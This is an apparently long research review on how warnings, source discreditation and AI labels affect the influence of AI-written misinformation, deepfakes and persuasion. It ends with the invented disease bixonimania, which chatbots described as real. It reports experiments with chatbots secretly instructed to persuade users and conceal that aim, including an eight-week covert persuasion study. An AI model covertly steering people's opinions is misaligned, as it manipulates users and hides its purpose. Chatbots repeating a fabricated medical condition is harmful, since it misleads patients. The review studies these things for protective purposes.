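Spearing and colleagues offer several explanations for why a warning that lowered trust in AI did so little to reduce the influence of an AI-written article. People may think the warning doesn't apply to them because they would notice a falsehood. Or they may know too little about the subject to tell which claims are false. A general warning doesn't identify which parts of an AI system's writing are wrong, so someone who knows nothing about patents can only distrust all seven arguments or none.

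Another, less worrying explanation is that some of what people took from the article may have been reasoning they could assess for themselves. If a reader follows an argument that lower taxes encourage investment and finds it convincing, it doesn't matter much who wrote it. This could excuse many readers of the first article, which was one-sided opinion, but not anyone who relied on Professor Roberts's 30% figure, because a statistic is only as reliable as its source and this one was invented. The experiment cannot show how many people relied on it, because participants were asked for their opinions on economic policy and not whether they believed the figure.

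People do discount a claim when they learn something bad about the particular person who made it. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, tested this without any AI. In their first experiment, 292 Americans each read five invented news stories. In one, a health researcher claimed that a blood pressure drug also treated the symptoms of menopause. This claim was followed by a gynaecologist's statement that it was false, a report that the researcher had failed to disclose funding from the drug's maker, both, or neither. The report about funding is a source discreditation, an attack on the credibility of whoever made the claim. Each participant saw all four versions, each with a different story, along with a control story that contained no false claim.

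| What followed the false claim | Reliance on it, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.87 |
| Discreditation of the source | 5.17 |
| Correction of the claim | 4.62 |
| Both | 4.17 |
| Control story without the claim | 4.11 |

With the control story as the baseline, discrediting the source removed about 60% of the claim's influence, correcting the claim removed about 80%, and doing both removed almost all of it. Inoculation and debunking together removed less, an estimated three quarters of the trickle-down article's influence.

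Several differences could explain why the discreditation worked better than the AI inoculation. It came after the claim and gave a specific reason to doubt it. It also dealt with stories about a restaurant closing or a band cancelling a concert, which need less background knowledge than economics. It ended by telling people to disregard what they had read, which the inoculation did not do.

A second experiment, with 564 people, comes closer to the case of a chatbot. The false claim came either from a person, such as Dr Alana Rivett, or from a media outlet, such as the invented *Frontier Magazine*. Ecker and colleagues discredited the source by pointing to a conflict of interest or a history of false claims. Every method they tried reduced reliance on the claim, but a history of false claims reduced it more when the source was a person (from 6.63 to 4.71) than when it was an outlet (from 6.71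 to 5.30). The researchers think people accept that media outlets sometimes get things wrong because they publish a great deal, often in a hurry. Chatbots also produce a great deal of text and have a reputation for occasional mistakes, so people may forgive them in the same way. If so, a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes gives people little reason to doubt any particular answer. This is an inference, since neither experiment included a chatbot.

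Discrediting a source also made people less willing to believe new claims from it. When the source was a person with a history of false claims, belief in their new claims fell from 5.86 to 4.10. This is an advantage over a correction, which deals with one claim at a time. But Ecker and colleagues suspect the benefit may not last, because it depends on people remembering where a claim came from. They took all their measurements within minutes of reading.

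### Better inoculations

Inoculation might work better if people take an active part in it. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a preprint, describes an experiment in which 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading, AI-written one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before the misleading article, some people read only an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, while others read the same explanation and then did an educational activity. Both inoculations lowered trust in AI and reduced, but did not eliminate, the article's effect on beliefs. The one with the activity worked better.

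A passive inoculation worked for sunscreen but had no clear effect for trickle-down economics. Spearing and colleagues would expect such differences because they think a warning helps most when people know enough about a subject to find objections but would not look for any unprompted. But it is a guess that people know more about sunscreen than about economics. The inoculation experiments had about 100 people per group, so their results could also easily differ by chance.

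A larger body of evidence favors warning people in advance. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based research consortium, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, corrective information given before exposure was the most consistently effective countermeasure, while content labels varied widely in effectiveness. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two of the Panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), describe the preventive measures as brief explanations of how AI systems generate content, reminders that they make errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. These measures reduced how credible people found misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

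The inoculation against ChatGPT's article was a measure of this kind. Its estimated effect of 0.25 on agreement in the second experiment falls within that range, but its effect in the first was close to zero. However, the Panel's figures describe how accurate or credible people thought the content was. Asking "Is this article credible?" straight after a warning about AI reminds people to think about the source in a way that a question about tax policy does not. The figures may therefore overstate how much a warning changes people's conclusions.

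Valenzuela and Herasimenka also argue that false text is now a more serious risk than deepfakes, which are AI-made videos or recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Recent studies report that people find AI-written falsehoods more credible than before, while growing more sceptical of fake images and videos. But people can still draw conclusions from a video they know is fake.

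### The official who confessed

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments. They made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, 175 and then 275 Americans watched a minute of what looked like secret footage from a bar, in which a local government official called John Carter admitted to taking a bribe. An actor played the scene, and the researchers used software to replace his face with another actor's. Carter and the bribe were fictional.

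Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that only told them to be aware of deepfakes. Control groups saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

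In the first experiment, people who had read the specific warning gave an average of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. They also thought Carter less suitable for public office. The second experiment added the real footage, with and without warnings:

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
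| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29. Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the real video. The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect, relative to the control group. That is a good deal more than ChatGPT's disclaimer achieved for the article, but people still leaned towards thinking Carter was guilty.

In their third experiment, with 223 British adults, Clark and Lewandowsky used a different kind of video, which an AI system generated from three minutes of footage of an actor. It showed an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. When asked whether she had eaten a burger, people who read that the video was fake averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw the real video without a warning.

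Because some people presumably did not believe the warning, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who read a warning, saw the deepfake and said afterwards that it was fake. Participants had explained their guilt ratings in their own words, so the researchers could count how many of them judged the person guilty because of what the video showed.

| Experiment | People who accepted that the video was fake | Of these, judged the person guilty because of the video |
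|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 52 | 53.8% |
| 2 (bribe) | 47 | 44.7% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 30 | 50.0% |

In the first two experiments, 12.0% and 10.4% of the control groups judged Carter guilty because of the video of the apparent confession. About half of the people who said the confession was fake still used it against Carter.

### Did they really know it was fake?

There are two reasons to be cautious about taking these figures as evidence that knowing the source is not enough. First, the count of people who accepted that the video was fake seems to include those who answered only "maybe yes". Someone who thinks a video is maybe fake also thinks it is maybe real, and can reasonably say that Carter is maybe guilty. Second, the average guilt rating in this group was 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second, both below "maybe yes". Analyzing only people who were certain the video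 was fake would be a better test, though it would leave few people.

The other reason, which Clark and Lewandowsky raise themselves, is that participants may have lost track of which parts of the story they should believe. They were judging a fictional man, Carter, by a video that was fake within the story. The researchers reply that participants' written explanations dealt with the evidence in the story and did not suggest any confusion about its structure. They add that filmgoers readily judge fictional characters, and that few would think a character innocent of his crimes on screen because the film is fiction.

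That comparison seems to make the problem worse. A filmgoer who calls a character guilty is not making a mistake and will not report any confusion. If some participants watched the confession the same way, as the part of the story that reveals what Carter did, their answers are no evidence of how they would treat a fake video of their own mayor. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that they cannot rule this out.

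The warnings also affected people who saw the real video. When the researchers falsely told them it was a deepfake, the share who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The generic warning lowered guilt ratings for both the real and fake videos, even though it did not make people more likely to think either was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings.

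Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found a similar drawback with news. They showed people explainer videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Viewers then called more news false, but they were no better at telling true news from false. A warning can therefore reduce the influence of a falsehood by reducing the influence of all content, and an experiment that shows people only false content cannot detect this. Neither experiment with the trickle-down article included an accurate AI-written article on the subject.

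People judged whether a video was fake from the video itself as well as the warning. Of those who received the specific warning and thought the deepfake was fake, between 20% and 43%, depending on the experiment, gave the warning as a reason, and between 61.5% and 80% cited something in the video, such as visual defects. As deepfakes improve, people will find fewer defects to confirm a warning, and may believe it less often.

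### A fake witness with a good reputation

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) changed the story so that the person in the video accuses somebody else. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, with statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the state of the roads. Most then saw a deepfake podcast interview in which a woman said she had recognised Whittaker at the wheel. Before the video, some read a warning that it "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

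Each of the two experiments had 1,250 British participants, far more than the earlier ones. In both, the warning reduced how guilty people thought Whittaker was, but they still thought him guiltier than did a control group that had read only the briefing. The reduction in the first experiment was about three quarters of a standard deviation, by a rough conversion.

The researchers also wanted to know whether a warning works better when the witness seems less credible. In the first experiment they varied her accent, expecting British participants to trust an Indian accent less than a British one. Participants instead trusted the Indian accent more, perhaps because listeners more easily notice something unnatural in an AI voice with their own accent.

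In the less subtle second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local doctor, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The poor reputation made the accusation less damaging to Whittaker, but it did not strengthen the warning. By a rough conversion, the warning lowered guilt ratings by 0.73 standard deviations when the witness was a doctor and by 0.27 when she was a fraudster, probably because the fraudster's accusation had less influence to begin with. Even with both the warning and the bad reputation, the video had about half the effect of the doctor's video without a warning.

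The woman's reputation should not matter to anyone who accepts that the video is fake, because she never said the words. Yet among people who had read the warning, guilt ratings were still about 0.45 standard deviations higher for the doctor than for the fraudster, judging by the published statistics. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the warning said only that the content was likely to be false, and it matters who is speaking if the video might be real.

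As in the warehouse experiments, the control group leaves room for another interpretation. Its members read only the briefing, which never suggested that Whittaker was the driver, so they had no reason to suspect him. People who saw the video had at least heard the suggestion, and knew of no other suspect. A control group who read that somebody had falsely accused Whittaker, without seeing the accusation, would show how much the video adds. Spearing and colleagues think the lack of another suspect is part of the explanation, much like the missing cause in the story of the fire.

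### Damage to real politicians

Results from experiments with fictional officials and witnesses may not carry over to people the public already knows. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues used real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys over a week in 2021 and watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

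These videos avoid the problem of fiction inside fiction because they show two real politicians whose usual positions viewers knew. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them. Viewers' own political opinions did not move towards the positions expressed in the videos.

Immediately after the deepfake, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its statements point by point. They believed the video even less, but their opinion of the politician did not recover. Advice given beforehand on how to spot false news had almost no effect. By the end of the week, most of the damage had disappeared without any help from the corrections.

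*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people on fake videos that linked an innocent politician to a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos considerably damaged the politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or simpler editing, but false text alone did not. A journalistic fact-check then substantially reduced the damage and in some cases removed it.

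Whether people believed the misinformation might explain these results. If people think less of a politician because they believe a corruption story, a fact-check that ends the belief should also end most of the damage. Viewers of the Pelosi video mostly did not believe it, so a fact-check had little belief to remove. Their opinion of her fell for some reason that did not depend on thinking the video was real, possibly the unpleasantness of seeing her say such things. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also differed in their politicians and in the kind of accusation.

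Dan measured attitudes to a politician, while the studies that Valenzuela and Herasimenka reviewed measured whether people found a claim accurate. This difference may explain why Dan's result for text also seems to conflict with the view that text is now the greater danger. A false article may be effective at changing what people think about taxes, and a false video at changing what they think about a person.

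### After a few minutes, or a few months

In the experiments with the trickle-down article and the fake confessions, the researchers told people where the content came from and asked for their judgement only minutes later, so nobody had much time to forget. Many of the people who saw the confession could still say that it was fake. The researchers did not ask the article's readers who wrote it, but those readers had seen the author's name three times. The content influenced both groups anyway. So even perfect memory for an AI source would not be enough to protect people from the content.

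Neither set of experiments tested readers again later, so neither can show how much forgetting adds. A reader might forget the warning sooner than the article and end up agreeing with the article more than on the first day. They might also forget both, or remember only that something about the article was dubious.

The little evidence on the effects of delay concerns other kinds of warning. Franziska Marquart showed some participants an accusation that a genuine political video was misinformation or disinformation. Among the 788 people who answered twice, the accusation lowered the video's credibility, and this effect lasted for three days. It did not change the video's influence on policy preferences. Here too, people found a source less credible but went on using its information, although in this case the accusation was false.

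The protection from an inoculation against misinformation can last for weeks if people remember the inoculation. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five American studies. In one, people watched an inoculation video and later received a reminder. A reminder designed to strengthen memory preserved the full original effect for 30 days, while a reminder that stressed the threat of misinformation, or a second showing of the video, preserved about 86%. In some of the studies up to 60% of participants dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually interested.

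*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports an even longer-lasting effect. Researchers showed 375,597 British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotionally manipulative content. Among the 806 people who answered a quiz, those who had seen the video were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline, and the effect lasted five months. The video taught people to recognise a technique, which they can spot in any new headline, whoever wrote it. A warning about AI-generated content, however, only helps people who know they are looking at such content or remember that a claim came from it.

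## AI labels on persuasive messages, at once and after a delay

Few people will read a 300-word inoculation before every political post, but AI labels take a second to read, and lawmakers have begun to require them. A label might make readers discount a message at once, and it might also help weeks later if they still remember the label. Researchers have often tested the immediate effect but hardly ever the later one.

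### Four policy messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, gave them a short argument about it, and asked again. The four policies concerned geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), importing medicines, salaries for college athletes, and the liability of social media platforms for what users post. The researchers chose subjects on which few people have firm opinions, because a label can't reduce a message's effect if the message doesn't persuade anyone. GPT-4o wrote every argument, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model had written the text, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

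The arguments moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, but neither difference was reliable. Compared with no label, the AI label probably reduced the arguments' effect by no more than about 1.7 points, which is under a fifth of it, and may just as well have increased it by 2 points.

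Unlike most readers of the nutrition text, these readers noticed the label. It changed who many of them thought had written the text, but not what they thought of the policy. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the text, and 89.3% of those who saw the human label wrongly believed that a human had. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

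There are hints that an AI label makes a message slightly less persuasive. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who had not believed the label, the gap between the AI and the human expert grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older readers also responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. But a law that requires labels on AI text would leave most human text unlabelled, so the comparison between the AI label and no label matters more, and that difference was close to zero.

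The label called the AI an expert, which may have made it seem more credible. The arguments were also full of evidence, and the researchers think such writing persuades people whoever wrote it. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI systems start to write more personal messages. That seems likely, since a story about a sick relative is much less moving to a reader who knows the author has no relatives.

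### Naming the AI and naming its purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a plainer label, the European Union's design for marking AI-generated content. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide this aim. Nearly all of the participants knew they were talking to an AI. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

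A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more in their own minds and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, probably because they learned something new from the instructions. It isn't clear which part mattered most, because everyone in this group saw the aim, the method and the order to conceal together. An order to hide one's purpose would probably make most people wary, and many real campaigns would have no such order to disclose.

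### True posts marked down, false posts marked up

A label that makes no difference on average could still do harm if it lowered belief in true claims and raised it in false ones. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found this pattern among 433 people in China. Each participant read eight short posts about health and food in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four based on official articles that debunk rumours and four on the rumours themselves. Some posts, chosen at random, had the words "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI" in red at the top. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5 right after reading it.

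The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points. It raised the credibility of false posts, and the published coefficients seem to imply an increase of about 0.7 points, which is large on such a short scale. Among people with a more negative view of AI, the label lowered the credibility of true posts more. It also raised the credibility of false posts less in this group, but only for the food posts, not the disease posts.

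Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that looks factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. A simpler explanation may be that the label made people less sure of their first impressions. The researchers had used pilot tests to pick false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 and true ones that scored above 3.5, so this doubt would move ratings of both kinds towards the middle of the scale. Readers may also have taken the official-looking red notice as a sign that somebody had checked the post and found no more serious problem. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and with only eight posts, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

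How credible people find a text is not the same as whether it changes their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, especially compared with a human expert. In another experiment, people rated the source of some advice as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use the advice. Similarly, with ChatGPT's article on trickle-down economics, a warning lowered trust in AI but left agreement with the article about the same.

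### The sleeper effect

All these researchers asked for opinions within minutes of showing the message. A message that readers doubt at first can become more persuasive over time if the doubt fades before the message's influence does. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether this sleeper effect exists.

The idea came from a study of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield found that the film's effect on opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days, and suggested that people forget a suspect source sooner than its message. But when Hovland and Weiss tested this in 1951, most people could still name the source after the delay. The explanation then became that people still remember the source, but it stops coming to mind when they think about the subject, so they "remember what was said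 without thinking about who said it".

Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. Gillig and Greenwald looked for it seven times in the 1970s, with 656 people, and never saw agreement with a message rise over time. They found only a relative sleeper effect, in which messages from trusted sources become less persuasive over time, while messages from distrusted sources, which persuaded less to begin with, stay about as persuasive as they were. One review from 1973 advised researchers to assume that the stronger, absolute effect did not exist.

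*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments on the sleeper effect. In the first 16, people read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinions later in the same session. Opinions rose reliably in only 5 of 26 tests, and several of these rises disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. Four of the five rises occurred when people learned about the bad source after reading the message. The researchers concluded that a sleeper effect appears dependably only when readers pick out the message's main arguments, receive the reason for doubt after the message, and rate the source's trustworthiness straight away.

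The last experiment followed a design that had worked for another team in 1978. In the 1978 study, students read a magazine article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. A note from the editor then told them that new research had shown the conclusion to be false. At first, these students had about the same opinion of the four-day week as students who hadn't read the article. Six weeks later, an interviewer phoned them for a seemingly unrelated survey, and their opinions had moved towards the article's. Students who read the note before the article showed no such shift. Only 8.4% could recall what the note said.

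Pratkanis and colleagues explain this as differential decay. The article and the note act like two opposing messages, and the note loses its influence faster. If the reason for doubt comes first, people argue with the message as they read, so the doubt becomes part of what they remember about it.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. On average, agreement with the message's position rose over time by 0.08 standard deviations among people who had a reason to doubt the message. It rose as much among people who had read no message, so the average shows only a relative sleeper effect. The rise reached about 0.25 when readers were able and motivated to think about the message and the reason for doubt came after it. The rise was also larger when the doubt had at first cancelled the message's effect. When people had been persuaded despite their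 doubts, the effect faded.

In the 11 sets of data in this review that allowed the comparison, the rise was larger where fewer people remembered the reason for doubt, which fits the idea that forgetting the source is part of the cause. The rise was 0.22 when a notice had contradicted the message, compared with 0.02 when people had only learned that the source was untrustworthy. Some of that difference comes from timing, because the contradicting notices always followed the message. But even when people learned about an untrustworthy source after the message, the rise was only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. An AI label identifies the source without contradicting the message, so it belongs to the type of notice with weaker evidence for a rebound.

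### How long AI persuasion lasts

A rebound also requires the message to still be somewhat persuasive when the doubt fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with chatbots instructed to persuade them. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o.

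How much of a persuasive effect remains after a delay also depends on its initial size, and AI systems now have a larger initial effect than people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did, and 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Opinions were measured straight after the conversation, so these figures don't show whether the AI keeps its lead. In a separate experiment, the AI was over three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for a charity.

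In daily life, repetition might make up for fading, since people return to the same chatbot every day. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters. The researchers built their own chatbot, paid people to use it for ordinary purposes, and after four weeks gave some of them a version with hidden instructions. This version argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

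| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in the share who support a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The 21-point figure is based on how many people switched between supporting and not supporting the payment, so it is not comparable with the 9.74 points for the policy messages. The shift of 0.49 on a five-point scale equals about 12 points on a 100-point scale, close to what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

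The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of its users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. When it did, it used a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard over twice as many arguments but did not change their minds more.

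The two figures were also measured at different times. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before. If the 21 points faded as quickly as the effect of GPT-4o did, about 8 would be left after a month, which is still far more than 1. Among covert users who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the shift was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This is consistent with small doses wearing off fast, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

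A side experiment on the same platform falls between the two. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions of social media rose by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that increase (0.101) remained after three weeks.

### Whether a discount would fade first

These rates make it possible to work out roughly what a sleeper effect would look like for an AI message. Suppose a message moves opinion by 10 points and keeps 40% of its force each month, as GPT-4o's conversations roughly did. Suppose also that any doubt about it fades faster and keeps only 10% of its force each month (this figure is invented). The message's remaining influence, in points, would be:

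| | At once | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label that causes no doubt | 10 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Doubt that cancels half the effect | 5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Doubt that cancels all of it | 0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The top row describes the labels tested by Gallegos and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. These labels create no doubt that could fade, so the message's effect simply declines as usual. The middle row resembles the group that read the chatbot's instructions. The doubt wears off, but so does the message's effect, and opinion never rises. Only a doubt that cancels the whole message at first produces a visible rebound, and even that stays well below the effect the message would have had without the doubt. After two months the rows are almost the same, so the doubt gives some protection for a few weeks and none afterwards. If doubts about AI last longer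 than this, the protection would too.

Another reason not to expect a rebound in people who read a chatbot's instructions before talking to it is that they had grounds for doubt before the message. People who find out only afterwards that an AI wrote what they read get those grounds after the message. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) tested both orders with 997 people. Naming an AI as author or co-author in the byline made no reliable difference to how credible, readable or useful people found a news story. Learning afterwards that AI had been involved and that this had been concealed made people think both the story and its source less credible. These results are preliminary.

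As Long suggests, people may have objected more to the concealment than to the AI. To separate the two, the experiment would need a group who learned late for an innocent reason, such as a byline that failed to load. Long (2025) describes another experiment, which uses real posts by the CDC, the American public health agency. It also combines AI use with concealment, because participants in the late-disclosure group learn that the agency has been caught using AI without saying so.

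Late disclosure meets two of the conditions for a sleeper effect, because the doubt it raises comes after the message and has some effect. It is unknown whether that doubt then fades. Long asked about the story's credibility but not about opinions on its subject, and a story can lose credibility and still influence people.

No experiment appears to have labelled a persuasive message as AI-written and then asked the same people for their opinions again days or weeks later. Gallegos and colleagues told every participant at the end who had written the text, so those who had seen the human label learned only then that an AI wrote it, but the study did not ask them about the policy again. A second survey a month later, with a question about who wrote the text, would have shown whether people still knew and whether this affected their opinions.

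If a rebound does occur, reminding people of the source is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a 1953 experiment included in Kumkale and Albarracín's review, opinions fell slightly when researchers reminded people of the untrustworthy source just before asking again, and rose slightly when they did not, but neither change was reliable. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes a newer experiment in which sensational headlines at first made people doubt the information beneath them. Two weeks later belief had risen, including among people whom the researchers had reminded of the headline. A sensational headline is not an AI label, and readers may treat a bad style more leniently than a bad source. Still, reminding these people of their reason for doubt did not stop their belief from rising.

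## An invented disease that chatbots repeated

In the experiments on persuasion and correction, each claim went from an AI system to one reader and no further. Outside the laboratory, readers repeat claims to each other and authors cite them. Usually no one can trace how a false claim spread, but bixonimania, an eye condition that does not exist, is an exception. The woman who invented it has described how she did so, and most of the documents that repeated it are dated.

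### From a blog to a medical journal

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, taught students where language models get their information, and wanted an example of a false claim entering a model and reappearing in its output. In the Scientific American podcast interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she made up a university and a researcher because she expected them to count as good sources. She then mentioned the invented disease in a few places online. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review.

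| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| 26 April 2024 | First fake paper appears on Preprints.org |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | Second fake paper appears |
| 27 November 2024 | An article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cites the second fake paper |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
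| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the hoax |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second fake paper |

Anyone who read the papers could see that they were fake. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) reports 92% accuracy for some diagnostic software and calls this "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy, and one of its references is labelled "Fictional Reference". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial of blue light on "Fifty made-up individuals", funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Both papers list Lazljiv Izgubljenovic as lead author, a name that means roughly "lying loser". Preprints.org posted the first paper eleven days after receiving it and the second after two days. A moderator who read the results of the first or the methods section of the second could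 have rejected them.

Chatbots then began describing bixonimania as a real condition. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on *Nature*'s report, says Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition," Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some users had asked about the disease by name. Others had asked about eyelid colour and blue light, which is worse because they had not heard of the disease. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

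She attributes the result mainly to training data, the huge collections of web pages from which developers build language models. But at least the earliest answers probably came from web searches, because chatbots were describing the disease within weeks of the first blog post, and developers take months to train and release a model. According to La Nación (2026), the chatbot Perplexity also said that the disease affects one person in 90,000, a figure that appears in the first fake paper.

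The route matters because a chatbot that searches the web can link to its source, whereas one that answers from its training usually has no particular page to point to. If the early answers included links, a user who clicked could have found the reference to Starfleet Academy. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor La Nación mentions whether they included links. The chatbot could also have caught the fabrication, since a system that reads a page before summarising it would have had the words "this entire paper is made up" in its input.

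The journal article is the best-documented step. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). They wrote in their discussion that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research into the mechanism was under way. They cited the second fake paper, with its web address.

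So the origin was visible here too, and the authors, reviewers, editors and any later reader could have followed the link. They could have spotted problems from the abstract alone. Dermatologists classify skin into six Fitzpatrick types, I to VI, but the abstract reports results for types Q and Z. It gives the wavelength of "blue" light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. It also describes pinkness around the eyes, whereas the patients of Banchhor and colleagues had brown, brownish black or bluish grey discolouration.

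The article doesn't show how its authors found the fake paper, so we can't tell whether chatbots carried the disease into the medical literature. The authors may have asked a chatbot, or they may have typed a few words about blue light and dark circles into a search engine. Chatbots and dermatologists could each have taken the claim straight from the fake papers. Osmanovic Thunström thinks that the influence also ran the other way, and that chatbots treated the disease as more credible once a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. This is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing the same chatbots' answers before and after November 2024. Anyone who looked the disease up in 2025 could have found blog posts, two papers, a journal article and several chatbots that seemed to agree, but these were not independent sources, because they all went back to one team in Gothenburg.

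### Two late corrections

The journal retracted the article sixteen months after publication. The editor-in-chief's notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the journal no longer has confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work. The authors disagreed with the decision.

The notice does not contain the word "bixonimania". A doctor who remembers reading somewhere that blue light causes a new kind of dark circle could see the notice without realising that it concerns that belief. Like Sally with the tabloid, the doctor would need source memory to use the notice. Item memory would have been enough if the notice had named the disease.

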